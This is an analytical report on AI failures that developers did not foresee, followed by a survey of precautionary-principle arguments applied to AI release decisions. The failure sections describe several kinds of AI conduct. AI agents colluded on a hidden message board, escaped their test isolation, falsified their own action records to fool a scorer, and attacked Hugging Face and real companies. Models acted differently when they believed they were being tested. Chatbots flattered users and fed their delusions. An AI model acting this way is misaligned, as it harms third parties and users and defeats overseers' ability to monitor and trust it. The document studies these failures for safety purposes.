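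Researchers have also checked this technique on a planted flaw. In 2025, Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to write Python code in one style during tests and another in normal use. They then altered the model's internal activity, which got it to use its normal style even when the prompt made clear it was being tested. The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which difference in behaviour to look for.

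cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of tests but hardly estimates how much this changes its behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because a reader needs the size of the effect to decide how far to discount a good result. Without it, people can explain the same result in opposite ways. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real person's software project during a July 2026 evaluation, newer models behaved better in tests based on the incident. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the tests was responsible, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

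Testers have begun to state this limit openly. UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it tested only a limited number of scenarios and said it could not rule out that the models' awareness of being tested had affected the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

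Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, because it may decide that nobody real will get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the July evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model believed the situation was simulated. This seems right, since a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones in a test could make the same mistake in deployment.

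## AI failures found during testing and use

Some failures become apparent only when people use a model, or when a test goes wrong in a way its designers did not plan for. In the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, researchers had already described the underlying behaviour, but the companies either had not tested for it or had not expected it in those circumstances or on that scale.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

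On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. People posted examples online, including one of it praising a user for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

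Sycophancy was already well known. In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra used the word "sycophants" for models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. OpenAI's published rules for its models included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

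Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, asked experts to try the model and gave it to a small number of users. The automated tests and user trial went well, but some of the experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so these impressions were its only evidence against release. It released the update and later said this was the wrong decision.

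One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that OpenAI admitted putting too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The user trial had the same weakness because it measured whether people liked the model. People like flattery, so the sycophancy probably improved the trial's results, and a much larger trial could have been just as misleading.

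### Chatbots and delusions

Users noticed the flattery within days because it appeared in ordinary conversations and was easy to recognise. People took longer to notice that chatbots might be encouraging delusions. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had warned in 2023 that this could happen to people prone to psychosis. The problem became widely known in June 2025, when the New York Times reported on users who had lost touch with reality during long conversations with ChatGPT. That article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which links the April update to the endorsement of delusional ideas.

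In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent about 300 hours discussing an imaginary mathematical breakthrough with ChatGPT, which repeatedly told him the breakthrough was real. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined a sample of the conversation with tools that researchers at OpenAI and MIT had published that March. The tools flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in the sample for unwavering agreement with the user. OpenAI therefore had a method that could have detected the problem as it happened, at least in this case.

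Short test conversations are unlikely to reveal a harm that builds up over weeks. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Users who develop delusions are also unlikely to complain that the chatbot agrees with them, so the company may learn of the problem only from a relative, a doctor or a journalist.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users, or about 560,000 of some 800 million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Small trials can miss such users, since a trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about an even chance of including none of them. The estimate does not measure how many of these people ChatGPT harmed, because many would have been ill anyway.

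Several lawsuits allege that OpenAI knew about dangers of this kind. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes one, which claims that the chatbot fed the delusions of a woman's stalker and that OpenAI knew the stalker was dangerous. OpenAI says it has kept improving ChatGPT's ability to recognise distress and direct people to real-world support. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, OpenAI ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company. If Florida is right, the main failure was in how managers treated the warnings, as it was at NASA before the Challenger disaster.

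Published conversations offer some evidence of how often chatbots agree too readily. In November 2025, the Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that the chatbot said "yes" about ten times as often as "no", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. But users had chosen to share these conversations, so they may not be typical, and "yes" is often the right answer.

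### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each AI agent received one task and was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure what the models could do.

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Agents got around their isolation by exploiting weaknesses in software they shared, and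 some falsified parts of the records of their own actions.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

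The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but most joined in because they thought it would help the group. A few refused. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but continued when it took another agent's "GO" on the board as permission. The coding agent's safety case did not cover a similar hazard, the notes in shared code.

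The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. The table shows how long OpenAI took to understand what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
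| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about similar activity, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 4–8 | Agents cause an outage; OpenAI's repairs erase the message board, and agents build a new one |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
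| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |

Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, according to the public broadcaster KQED. OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were the attackers when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

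### What surprised the investigators

Cotra later listed five things she had been wrong about before the investigation:

- She expected a few agents, or several copies started by one agent, but found about 1,200 that OpenAI had launched separately.
- She had heard that agents left notes for each other, but did not expect several busy message boards.
- She thought the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks.
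- She did not expect agents to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.
- She did not expect them to work so hard at falsifying records, which they did to fool the automated scorer.

People had foreseen many of the attack's components. In 2016, OpenAI published an example of reward hacking in which an agent playing a boat-racing game circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. In 2025, Lewis Hammond and colleagues described collusion between AI agents as a major category of risk. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These included escapes from test environments and attempts to hide evidence of what the agents had done.

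It was much harder to foresee that impossible tasks would lead hundreds of separate agents to find each other, divide up the work and keep going for days. Even if a developer had a complete list of 20 single causes, these would form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, too many for engineers to study in detail. The July attack involved more than three causes. Besides being given impossible tasks, the agents were weakly isolated, had a lot of time to reason, and may have learned a habit of cooperating in other training.

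Cotra's list is useful because it records specific mistaken expectations, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI could not have foreseen the attack. She wrote it after the attack and did not have OpenAI's internal information beforehand. Some OpenAI staff had already seen a message board in May, so people inside the company knew part of what surprised her.

### Was the attack foreseeable?

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also notes that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

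OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it is a poor defence on foreseeability, because OpenAI had more reason to expect agents to escape from tests if labs widely knew that this happens. The reply is stronger if the other labs learned of the problem only later. Anthropic, for example, found its own incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack.

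Whether the attack was foreseeable depends, as in negligence cases, on how broadly one describes the harm. California has the better argument if the question is whether agents might leave their test environment and interfere with other people's computers, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet about six weeks before the attack. Hardly anyone could have predicted that 700 agents would cooperate to attack a particular company, but OpenAI did not need to predict this to prevent it. If staff had stopped the evaluation in June and fixed the problem, the larger attack would probably not have happened.

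OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not in these evaluations, where monitors might have caught the agents in time. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The LessWrong commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that reasonable monitoring would have been enough, because the warning signs were increasing during training and were not well hidden. However, OpenAI found that increase with monitors it had improved using knowledge of the attack, so its earlier monitors might have missed some of the signs.

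Hindsight can strongly affect such judgements. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, 24% of participants thought a city should pay for a precaution against a possible flood. When other participants learned that a flood had happened, 57% judged the city negligent for not taking the precaution. A jury that knows about the attack may likewise find the June alert more alarming than it seemed at the time.

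But hindsight does not explain everything, because the alert identified the behaviour itself and staff decided to let it continue. To judge that decision fairly, a court would need to know how many similar alerts staff received and how many came to nothing. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the missed signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in its summary, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have".

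### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began the check on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

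Anthropic told Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake left them connected. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then used a password or key from one of those systems to break into a security company. The research model broke into another company's systems and stopped when it identified them as real.

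Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is fairly strong evidence that those records contain no more incidents of this kind, but a search based on signs of internet access is less likely to find other kinds of failure.

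In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, after a deeper investigation, it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly. When Anthropic reran parts of the test, the research model usually continued the attack, although its earlier decision to stop had seemed encouraging.

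Anthropic had reported milder forms of both behaviours before release and does not consider the incidents a new kind of misalignment. But it had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. In the terms of the road-vehicle standard, this was a known hazard with an unknown triggering scenario. Anthropic has since added such tests and says other gaps probably remain.

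Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents but not every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

### Finding failures that nobody listed

One way companies can look for failures they did not test for is to group real conversations by topic. In December 2024, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a tool that uses a language model to summarise conversations without private details, then groups similar ones and names each group. It revealed a network of accounts generating spam for search engines. Each conversation had looked harmless, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would probably have missed the pattern.

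Clio can reveal unexpected kinds of use because it does not need a predefined list of failures. It is less suited to finding rare harms because it hides very small groups of conversations to protect users' privacy. It could also miss a mistake that goes unnoticed in an ordinary conversation. For example, if a coding agent overwrites a customer's file but reports success, the summary may show only that the agent helped with some code.

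In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described another approach, in which a new model answers anonymised requests from past conversations and a second model checks the answers for bad behaviour. They found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, because a training fault had rewarded superficial use of the browser. It is also harder for models to tell that they are being tested when the requests are real.

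Replaying a conversation cannot show how the user would have reacted to the new answer. This matters for delusions, which may develop over hundreds of messages as the user and the chatbot influence each other. Past conversations also contain few examples of uses that become common only once a more capable model is available.

Incident reports can reveal harms that the developer's own records do not. The AI Incident Database, public since 2020, contains more than 1,000 incidents, but it relies heavily on news stories, so it misses most failures that journalists never hear about. METR's 44 incidents include some that companies had not made public. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint, but refused to give details of every case.

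These counts use different definitions, so readers cannot use them to compare companies' records or tell whether failures are becoming more common. Companies also choose most of what they disclose, and a company that searches its records and publishes the results can look more dangerous than one that never searched. If companies shared complete records, researchers could use the Good–Turing method to estimate how often new types of failure will appear. With only selected cases, the estimate would mostly reflect what companies chose to report.

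Outside investigators can correct a company's account. Many early reports said that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers, but Wijk and colleagues showed that most focused more on the scorer than on the answers. However, the three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to answer seven agreed questions about a period OpenAI chose. They did not examine how the behaviour had developed in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

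More time and data made a large difference to the investigation. The investigators started with about 285 transcripts and ended with about 1,300, and they did not learn until their second-to-last day that agents had falsified records. Three people could not read that much material, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and the investigators could not rule out that some had misled them. Anthropic found a similar weakness when it tested its monitors on its own incidents. One monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated.

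Investigators may also soften a report to keep a company willing to cooperate. Wijk and colleagues admit that they considered this when drafting their report, though they stand by its conclusions. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents gives investigators more time, initially eight weeks, and allows staff to share confidential information. It also covers transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents, which gives the investigators some chance of finding failures that Anthropic did not know to ask about.

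## Arguments for and against precaution under ignorance

Investigators could study the attack on Hugging Face because the damage was small enough to repair. But a company deciding whether to train or release its next model has to choose before anyone knows how that model will fail. Some people think this ignorance is itself a reason to hold back, and many of their arguments come from a long dispute about the precautionary principle. The term covers any rule that permits or requires protective action before scientists have established that a serious harm will happen.

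### Versions of the principle

Governments agreed on the best-known version of the precautionary principle in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, states facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The principle does not specify what a state should do.

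In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), an account by the network that convened the meeting, they wanted people to take precautions even if scientists had not fully established some causes and effects, and wanted anyone proposing a risky activity to bear the burden of proof.

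The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that such rules have three parts: a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. The table lists these parts for both versions and for the World Charter for Nature, an earlier United Nations document.

| Version | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Possible adverse effects | People do not fully understand the effects | Do not proceed |
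| Rio (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | There is a threat but no full certainty | Do not use uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread (1998) | Harm to health or the environment | There is a threat, even if some causes are unproven | Take precautions; proponents bear the burden of proof |

When supporters of precaution say a company should bear the burden of proof, they usually mean that it must meet an agreed standard of evidence, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Critics often assume that the company must show with certainty that its product is safe. Who bears the burden also affects how much anyone learns about the risks, because a company that must show its product is safe has a reason to study it, while one that can sell until someone else proves harm may prefer not to.

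The knowledge condition is harder to apply to unforeseen failures. The philosopher Hopster notes that scholars who disagree on most other matters agree that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm. But nobody can show that a particular failure is realistic before thinking of it.

One answer is to look for evidence about the kind of system instead of about the particular failure. The European Environment Agency advises considering the ratio of knowledge to ignorance about whatever is being assessed. Toxicologists already allow for unknowns in a similar way. They usually take a dose that seems acceptable in animals and divide it by 100 to set a limit for people, without listing every way people might react differently. For AI, the evidence could include how often earlier models surprised their developers. Such surprises make some unlisted failure a realistic possibility, but they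 do not show that the failure would be catastrophic.

### Does precaution rule out every option?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of strong versions of the principle, which call for regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he objects that these versions give no guidance, because every option carries such a risk. A country that gives up nuclear power to avoid an accident may burn more coal. A regulator that demands more tests of a new drug protects patients from side effects but keeps the drug from others who need it.

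The same difficulty arises with AI. Suppose a hospital wants to use the coding agent to repair security flaws in its records system. Releasing the agent might cause an unforeseen failure, and withholding it leaves the flaws open to attackers. A rule that prohibits any choice with a possible serious risk would therefore forbid both releasing the agent and withholding it.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they see only some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed gains, and vivid dangers more than familiar ones. In an AI company, the bias could instead weigh against precaution, because managers see the revenue they would lose by waiting more easily than the harm a failure might do to strangers.

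Sunstein accepts weaker versions of the precautionary principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration, but calls them truisms, since reasonable people buy smoke alarms without being certain of a fire. These versions are still useful against people who demand certainty before acting. He cites a survey in which almost a fifth of Americans opposed any costly action on global warming until they could be sure it was a problem.

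The dilemma objection, as Steel calls it in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, is that weak versions of the precautionary principle are trivial and strong ones are incoherent. A popular reply is to require a minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies. Steel rejects this reply because the precaution's own side effects may also meet the minimum, and the principle would then recommend both taking the precaution and not taking it.

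Steel proposes adjusting the damage, knowledge and remedy conditions to each other. The result must be consistent, meaning that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. It must also be efficient, meaning that people choose the least costly precaution that passes this test. Scientific uncertainty must not become a reason to delay action indefinitely.

In the hospital's case, a rule to ban anything that might cause irreversible harm fails the test, because the ban might lead to a deadly attack on the hospital. A narrower rule could require a cheap alternative whenever there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm. Under this rule, the hospital might let the agent propose repairs and have a person install them, provided there is no similar evidence that this extra step would cause irreversible harm. Steel's approach answers the charge of incoherence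 well, but people must still judge how much evidence is enough, and they may disagree about that as much as about the original risk.

### Reasoning from the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower principle in 2006, based on the maximin rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and B either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the probabilities, B seems the better choice.

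Gardiner, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, would use maximin only under certain conditions:

- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond what the safe option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Steel and Sunstein both object that the choice is then too easy, because many other decision rules would give the same answer. Gardiner's cases therefore offer little guidance when safety requires large sacrifices. Sunstein applies the point to AI in *‘We simply do not know’*, a later essay on regulating without probabilities. He argues that eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so people would not "care little" about what they gave up.

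That seems right for AI development as a whole, but Gardiner's conditions may hold for smaller decisions. If the developer could stop the coding agent from leaving notes in shared code with almost no downside for customers, it would not need to know the probability of harm to decide that it should.

Cautious rules can also conflict. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying. Adding a chemical might save it, might be unnecessary or might make no difference, but would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the lake's death as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. Maximin, which selects the option with the least bad worst outcome, favors doing nothing, because the worst outcome is −12 without the chemical and −17 with it. Minimax regret selects the option that could fall least short of the best choice in hindsight. Doing nothing could fall short by 7 points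 and adding the chemical by 5, so this rule favors the chemical. Examples like this give some support to *There is no core to precaution*, which disputes that any single rule can capture what precaution means.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. One is ambiguity aversion, deciding as if the odds were unfavourable when nobody can state them precisely. The other is risk avoidance, giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are clear. An AI developer that is cautious only because of ambiguity could relax after measuring a small failure rate, while one that avoids risk might remain cautious.

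Sunstein proposes that regulators make a rough cost-benefit comparison without probabilities, asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much they would lose by avoiding it. A society that followed maximin for every uncertain catastrophe could spend all its money on the first few and have none left for very likely harms. But Sunstein considers strong protection reasonable, including against AI, when the chance of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

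### Ruin and fat tails

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would apply the principle only to ruin, meaning widespread and permanent harm such as human extinction. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local, but argue that it fails for ruin because no finite gain can offset an infinite loss.

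Another argument for precaution is that small risks of ruin add up, so they should not be judged separately. If each attempt carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 1% over 100 attempts and 63% over 10,000. An AI company that accepts a small risk of catastrophe from each new model should therefore consider how many models it and others will build. However, the total risk does not approach certainty if the risk from each new model shrinks fast enough. If the first model carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the last, the total never exceeds 2%.

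A further problem with treating ruin as an infinite loss is that stopping AI research might also lead to extinction, for example if people then failed to prevent a terrible pandemic. If continuing and stopping both carry some chance of an infinite loss, the expected loss is infinite either way, and people have to compare the probabilities after all.

Taleb and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by asking whether harm could spread, a question they think people can often answer without knowing what the harm will be. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops, whose effects they think could spread around the world, but not to nuclear power, whose harm they consider more limited. Sunstein now considers both examples badly out of date, which suggests that it is hard to be confident about which technologies threaten ruin. The test is still useful for design. An agent that works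 on one isolated computer can do only local harm, while one whose notes instruct other companies' agents can spread a mistake before anyone has identified it.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, reached a related conclusion from economics. People have observed few extreme events, so they cannot estimate precisely how likely such events are. Allowing for that uncertainty produces a "fat tail", in which the probability of an outcome falls slowly as the outcome gets worse. If the damage grows faster than the probability falls, the expected loss has no limit. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

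For illustration, Weitzman assumed a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance that it would do so by more than 20°C. He admitted that these figures were extremely crude. In 2021, the UN's climate panel judged that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause 2 to 5°C of warming. Research had made extreme warming look less likely, though the two sets of figures do not measure quite the same thing.

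Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem depends on strong assumptions. In a simplified version, the probability of being left with very low consumption c is proportional to cᵏ, and a number α measures how strongly people dislike such losses. The expected loss is finite only if

2 + k − α > 0.

A smaller k means a fatter tail. With k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, the left side is 1, so the loss is finite even though the tail is fat. With k = 1 and α = 3.5, the left side is −0.5, so the loss is infinite.

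Nordhaus also finds the infinite case unrealistic. It implies that the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 followed by a million zeros. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect which policy people choose. Weitzman kept the loss finite by putting a very large value on avoiding the end of civilisation, so the answer depends heavily on that value.

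Nordhaus suggests checking whether a decision stops changing as people consider rarer events. For example, a building code might keep houses 100 metres from a fault line, based on the worst earthquake in a century. If planning for earthquakes that happen once in 1,000 or 10,000 years barely changes the distance, the rarest earthquakes matter little to the decision. If the distance keeps growing, there is no best policy. Nordhaus found no convincing example of this in climate change but still thought that rare disasters could be extremely important.

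### When waiting is worth the cost

A company can accept a risk, reject it, or postpone the decision. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why postponing an irreversible step can be valuable. Suppose a government can flood a valley for a dam now or decide in ten years. If it compares only the average benefits of the dam and the valley, it ignores that leaving the valley alone keeps both choices open. It could still build the dam later if the valley turned out to be less valuable than people thought, but it could not restore the valley after flooding it.

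Some decisions about AI are easier to reverse than others. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but a company that publishes a model's parameters cannot recall every copy. Waiting helps only if people use the time to learn something or prepare.

Suppose releasing a model now yields 100, but there is a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that would cost L. The expected value of releasing now is

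100 − 0.01L.

The developer could instead wait, at a cost of 5. If there is a flaw, the delay exposes it with probability d, and the developer cancels the release. If there is no flaw or the developer misses it, the release goes ahead and yields 95, minus L if there is a flaw. Waiting is therefore worth

95 − d − 0.01(1 − d)L.

The middle term accounts for the benefit of release that the developer gives up when it finds a flaw. Stopping altogether is worth zero. The table shows which choice has the highest expected value.

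| Chance that waiting exposes a flaw (d) | Release now if L is below | Wait if L is between | Stop if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | Never | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 5,100 | 5,100 and about 10,500 | About 10,500 |
| 0.6 | About 933 | About 933 and 23,600 | 23,600 |
| 0.9 | About 656 | About 656 and 94,100 | 94,100 |

If d is zero, waiting is 5 worse than releasing now, however severe the flaw. Waiting is never the best choice if d is below about 5%. A developer that fears a catastrophe but expects to learn almost nothing from a delay should therefore choose between releasing and stopping.

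Estimating d is difficult. The best tool Sheshadri and colleagues tested found planted flaws in 58% of attempts, close to the 0.6 in the table, but a flaw nobody can imagine is probably harder to detect.

A delay can be worthwhile even if it reveals nothing new, provided the developer uses it to build protection. Suppose better backups and shutdown procedures would halve the damage. Waiting would then be worth 95 − 0.005L, which is more than the value of releasing now if L exceeds 1,000.

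The 1% is also uncertain, and it should include the chance that the developer's safety argument is wrong. Sunstein recommends a break-even calculation when people know only a range. If L is 10,000 and d is 0.6, waiting is better than releasing now whenever the chance of a flaw exceeds about 1 in 1,200. The developer then needs to judge only whether the chance is above that figure, which is easier than estimating the chance exactly. With no evidence about the chance of a flaw, though, the developer has no good way to judge even that.

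### Do unknown benefits cancel unknown harms?

A common objection to precaution is that an AI model may have unknown benefits as well as unknown harms, so the two should cancel out. Ord and colleagues used similar reasoning about dropping a pencil. Unexpected effects can be beneficial. Sildenafil, now sold as Viagra, was first developed to treat heart pain before researchers discovered that it treats erectile dysfunction.

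Unknown benefits and harms cancel out only if they are equally likely and equally large, and we cannot infer either from ignorance. Sunstein calls it arbitrary to treat possibilities as equally likely merely because nobody knows their probabilities. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for the similar mistake of treating the real world like a casino, where the odds are known. Companies also search hard for benefits they can sell, so they may have missed more harms than benefits.

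Suppose the model in the worked example also has a separate 1% chance of an unexpected benefit as large as L. The expected value of releasing now is then 100 whatever L is, but waiting can still be better because a developer that waits will usually still get the benefit later. With d at 0.6, waiting becomes better than releasing now once L exceeds about 943, compared with 933 without the possible benefit. If the delay also destroys 5% of the unexpected benefit, the threshold rises only to about 1,030.

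However, the same unexpected benefit removes the case for a permanent ban, because a ban would give it up forever. The objection is much weaker against a useful delay. It would be stronger if people died during the delay of diseases that the model could have cured, since they would never receive the benefit.

### Economic models of caution about AI

Economists have made similar calculations for whole societies. The economist Charles Jones published a model in 2024 that asks how long people should use an AI technology that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Using it for longer is worthwhile as long as

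value of a year of life, in years of consumption < growth rate / annual risk.

Jones models an AI technology that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of human extinction. In the model, people should use the technology until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, where 10 is the growth rate divided by the risk. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about 6 times a year's consumption today. This ratio rises as people get richer, because extra goods matter less to them compared with being alive. If each doubling of consumption makes people happier by the same amount, they should use the technology for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, with about a one in three chance of extinction along the way. If extra consumption loses its value faster, which is another standard assumption, they should stop after about four and a half years, having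 accepted a risk of about 4%.

The answer also depends heavily on the annual risk. At 2% a year, the right side falls to 5, so people should not use the technology at all, even under the assumption that previously gave 40 years. Nobody has evidence that reliably distinguishes a 1% risk from a 2% risk, so the model is more useful for showing what the decision depends on than for setting a date. Jones also finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI would help them live longer, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra goods.

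In a 2025 paper, Jones considered spending money to reduce AI risk instead of giving up the technology. American regulators value preventing one death at around $10 million. On that basis, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per head. Jones concluded that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk could be justified, even without counting future generations. This conclusion holds only if the spending reduces the risk.

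In a 2023 model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, a new technology raises productivity but may cause a disaster, after which some industries that have adopted it cannot switch back. People become more confident that it is safe as time passes without a disaster, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a more productive technology calls for slower adoption. Private companies adopt it too quickly because they do not bear all the damage.

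This is a good argument for gradual release, but it depends on the dangers of a technology usually becoming apparent in time, and the Nimrod's did not. A year without incidents from one AI model may also be weak evidence that the next is safe.

### Resilience and demands for evidence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think policymakers should not base drastic measures on probabilities of catastrophe that nobody can justify. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they recommend policies that work reasonably well whichever view of AI turns out to be right. They favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong, for example by strengthening computer security and reporting incidents. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone.

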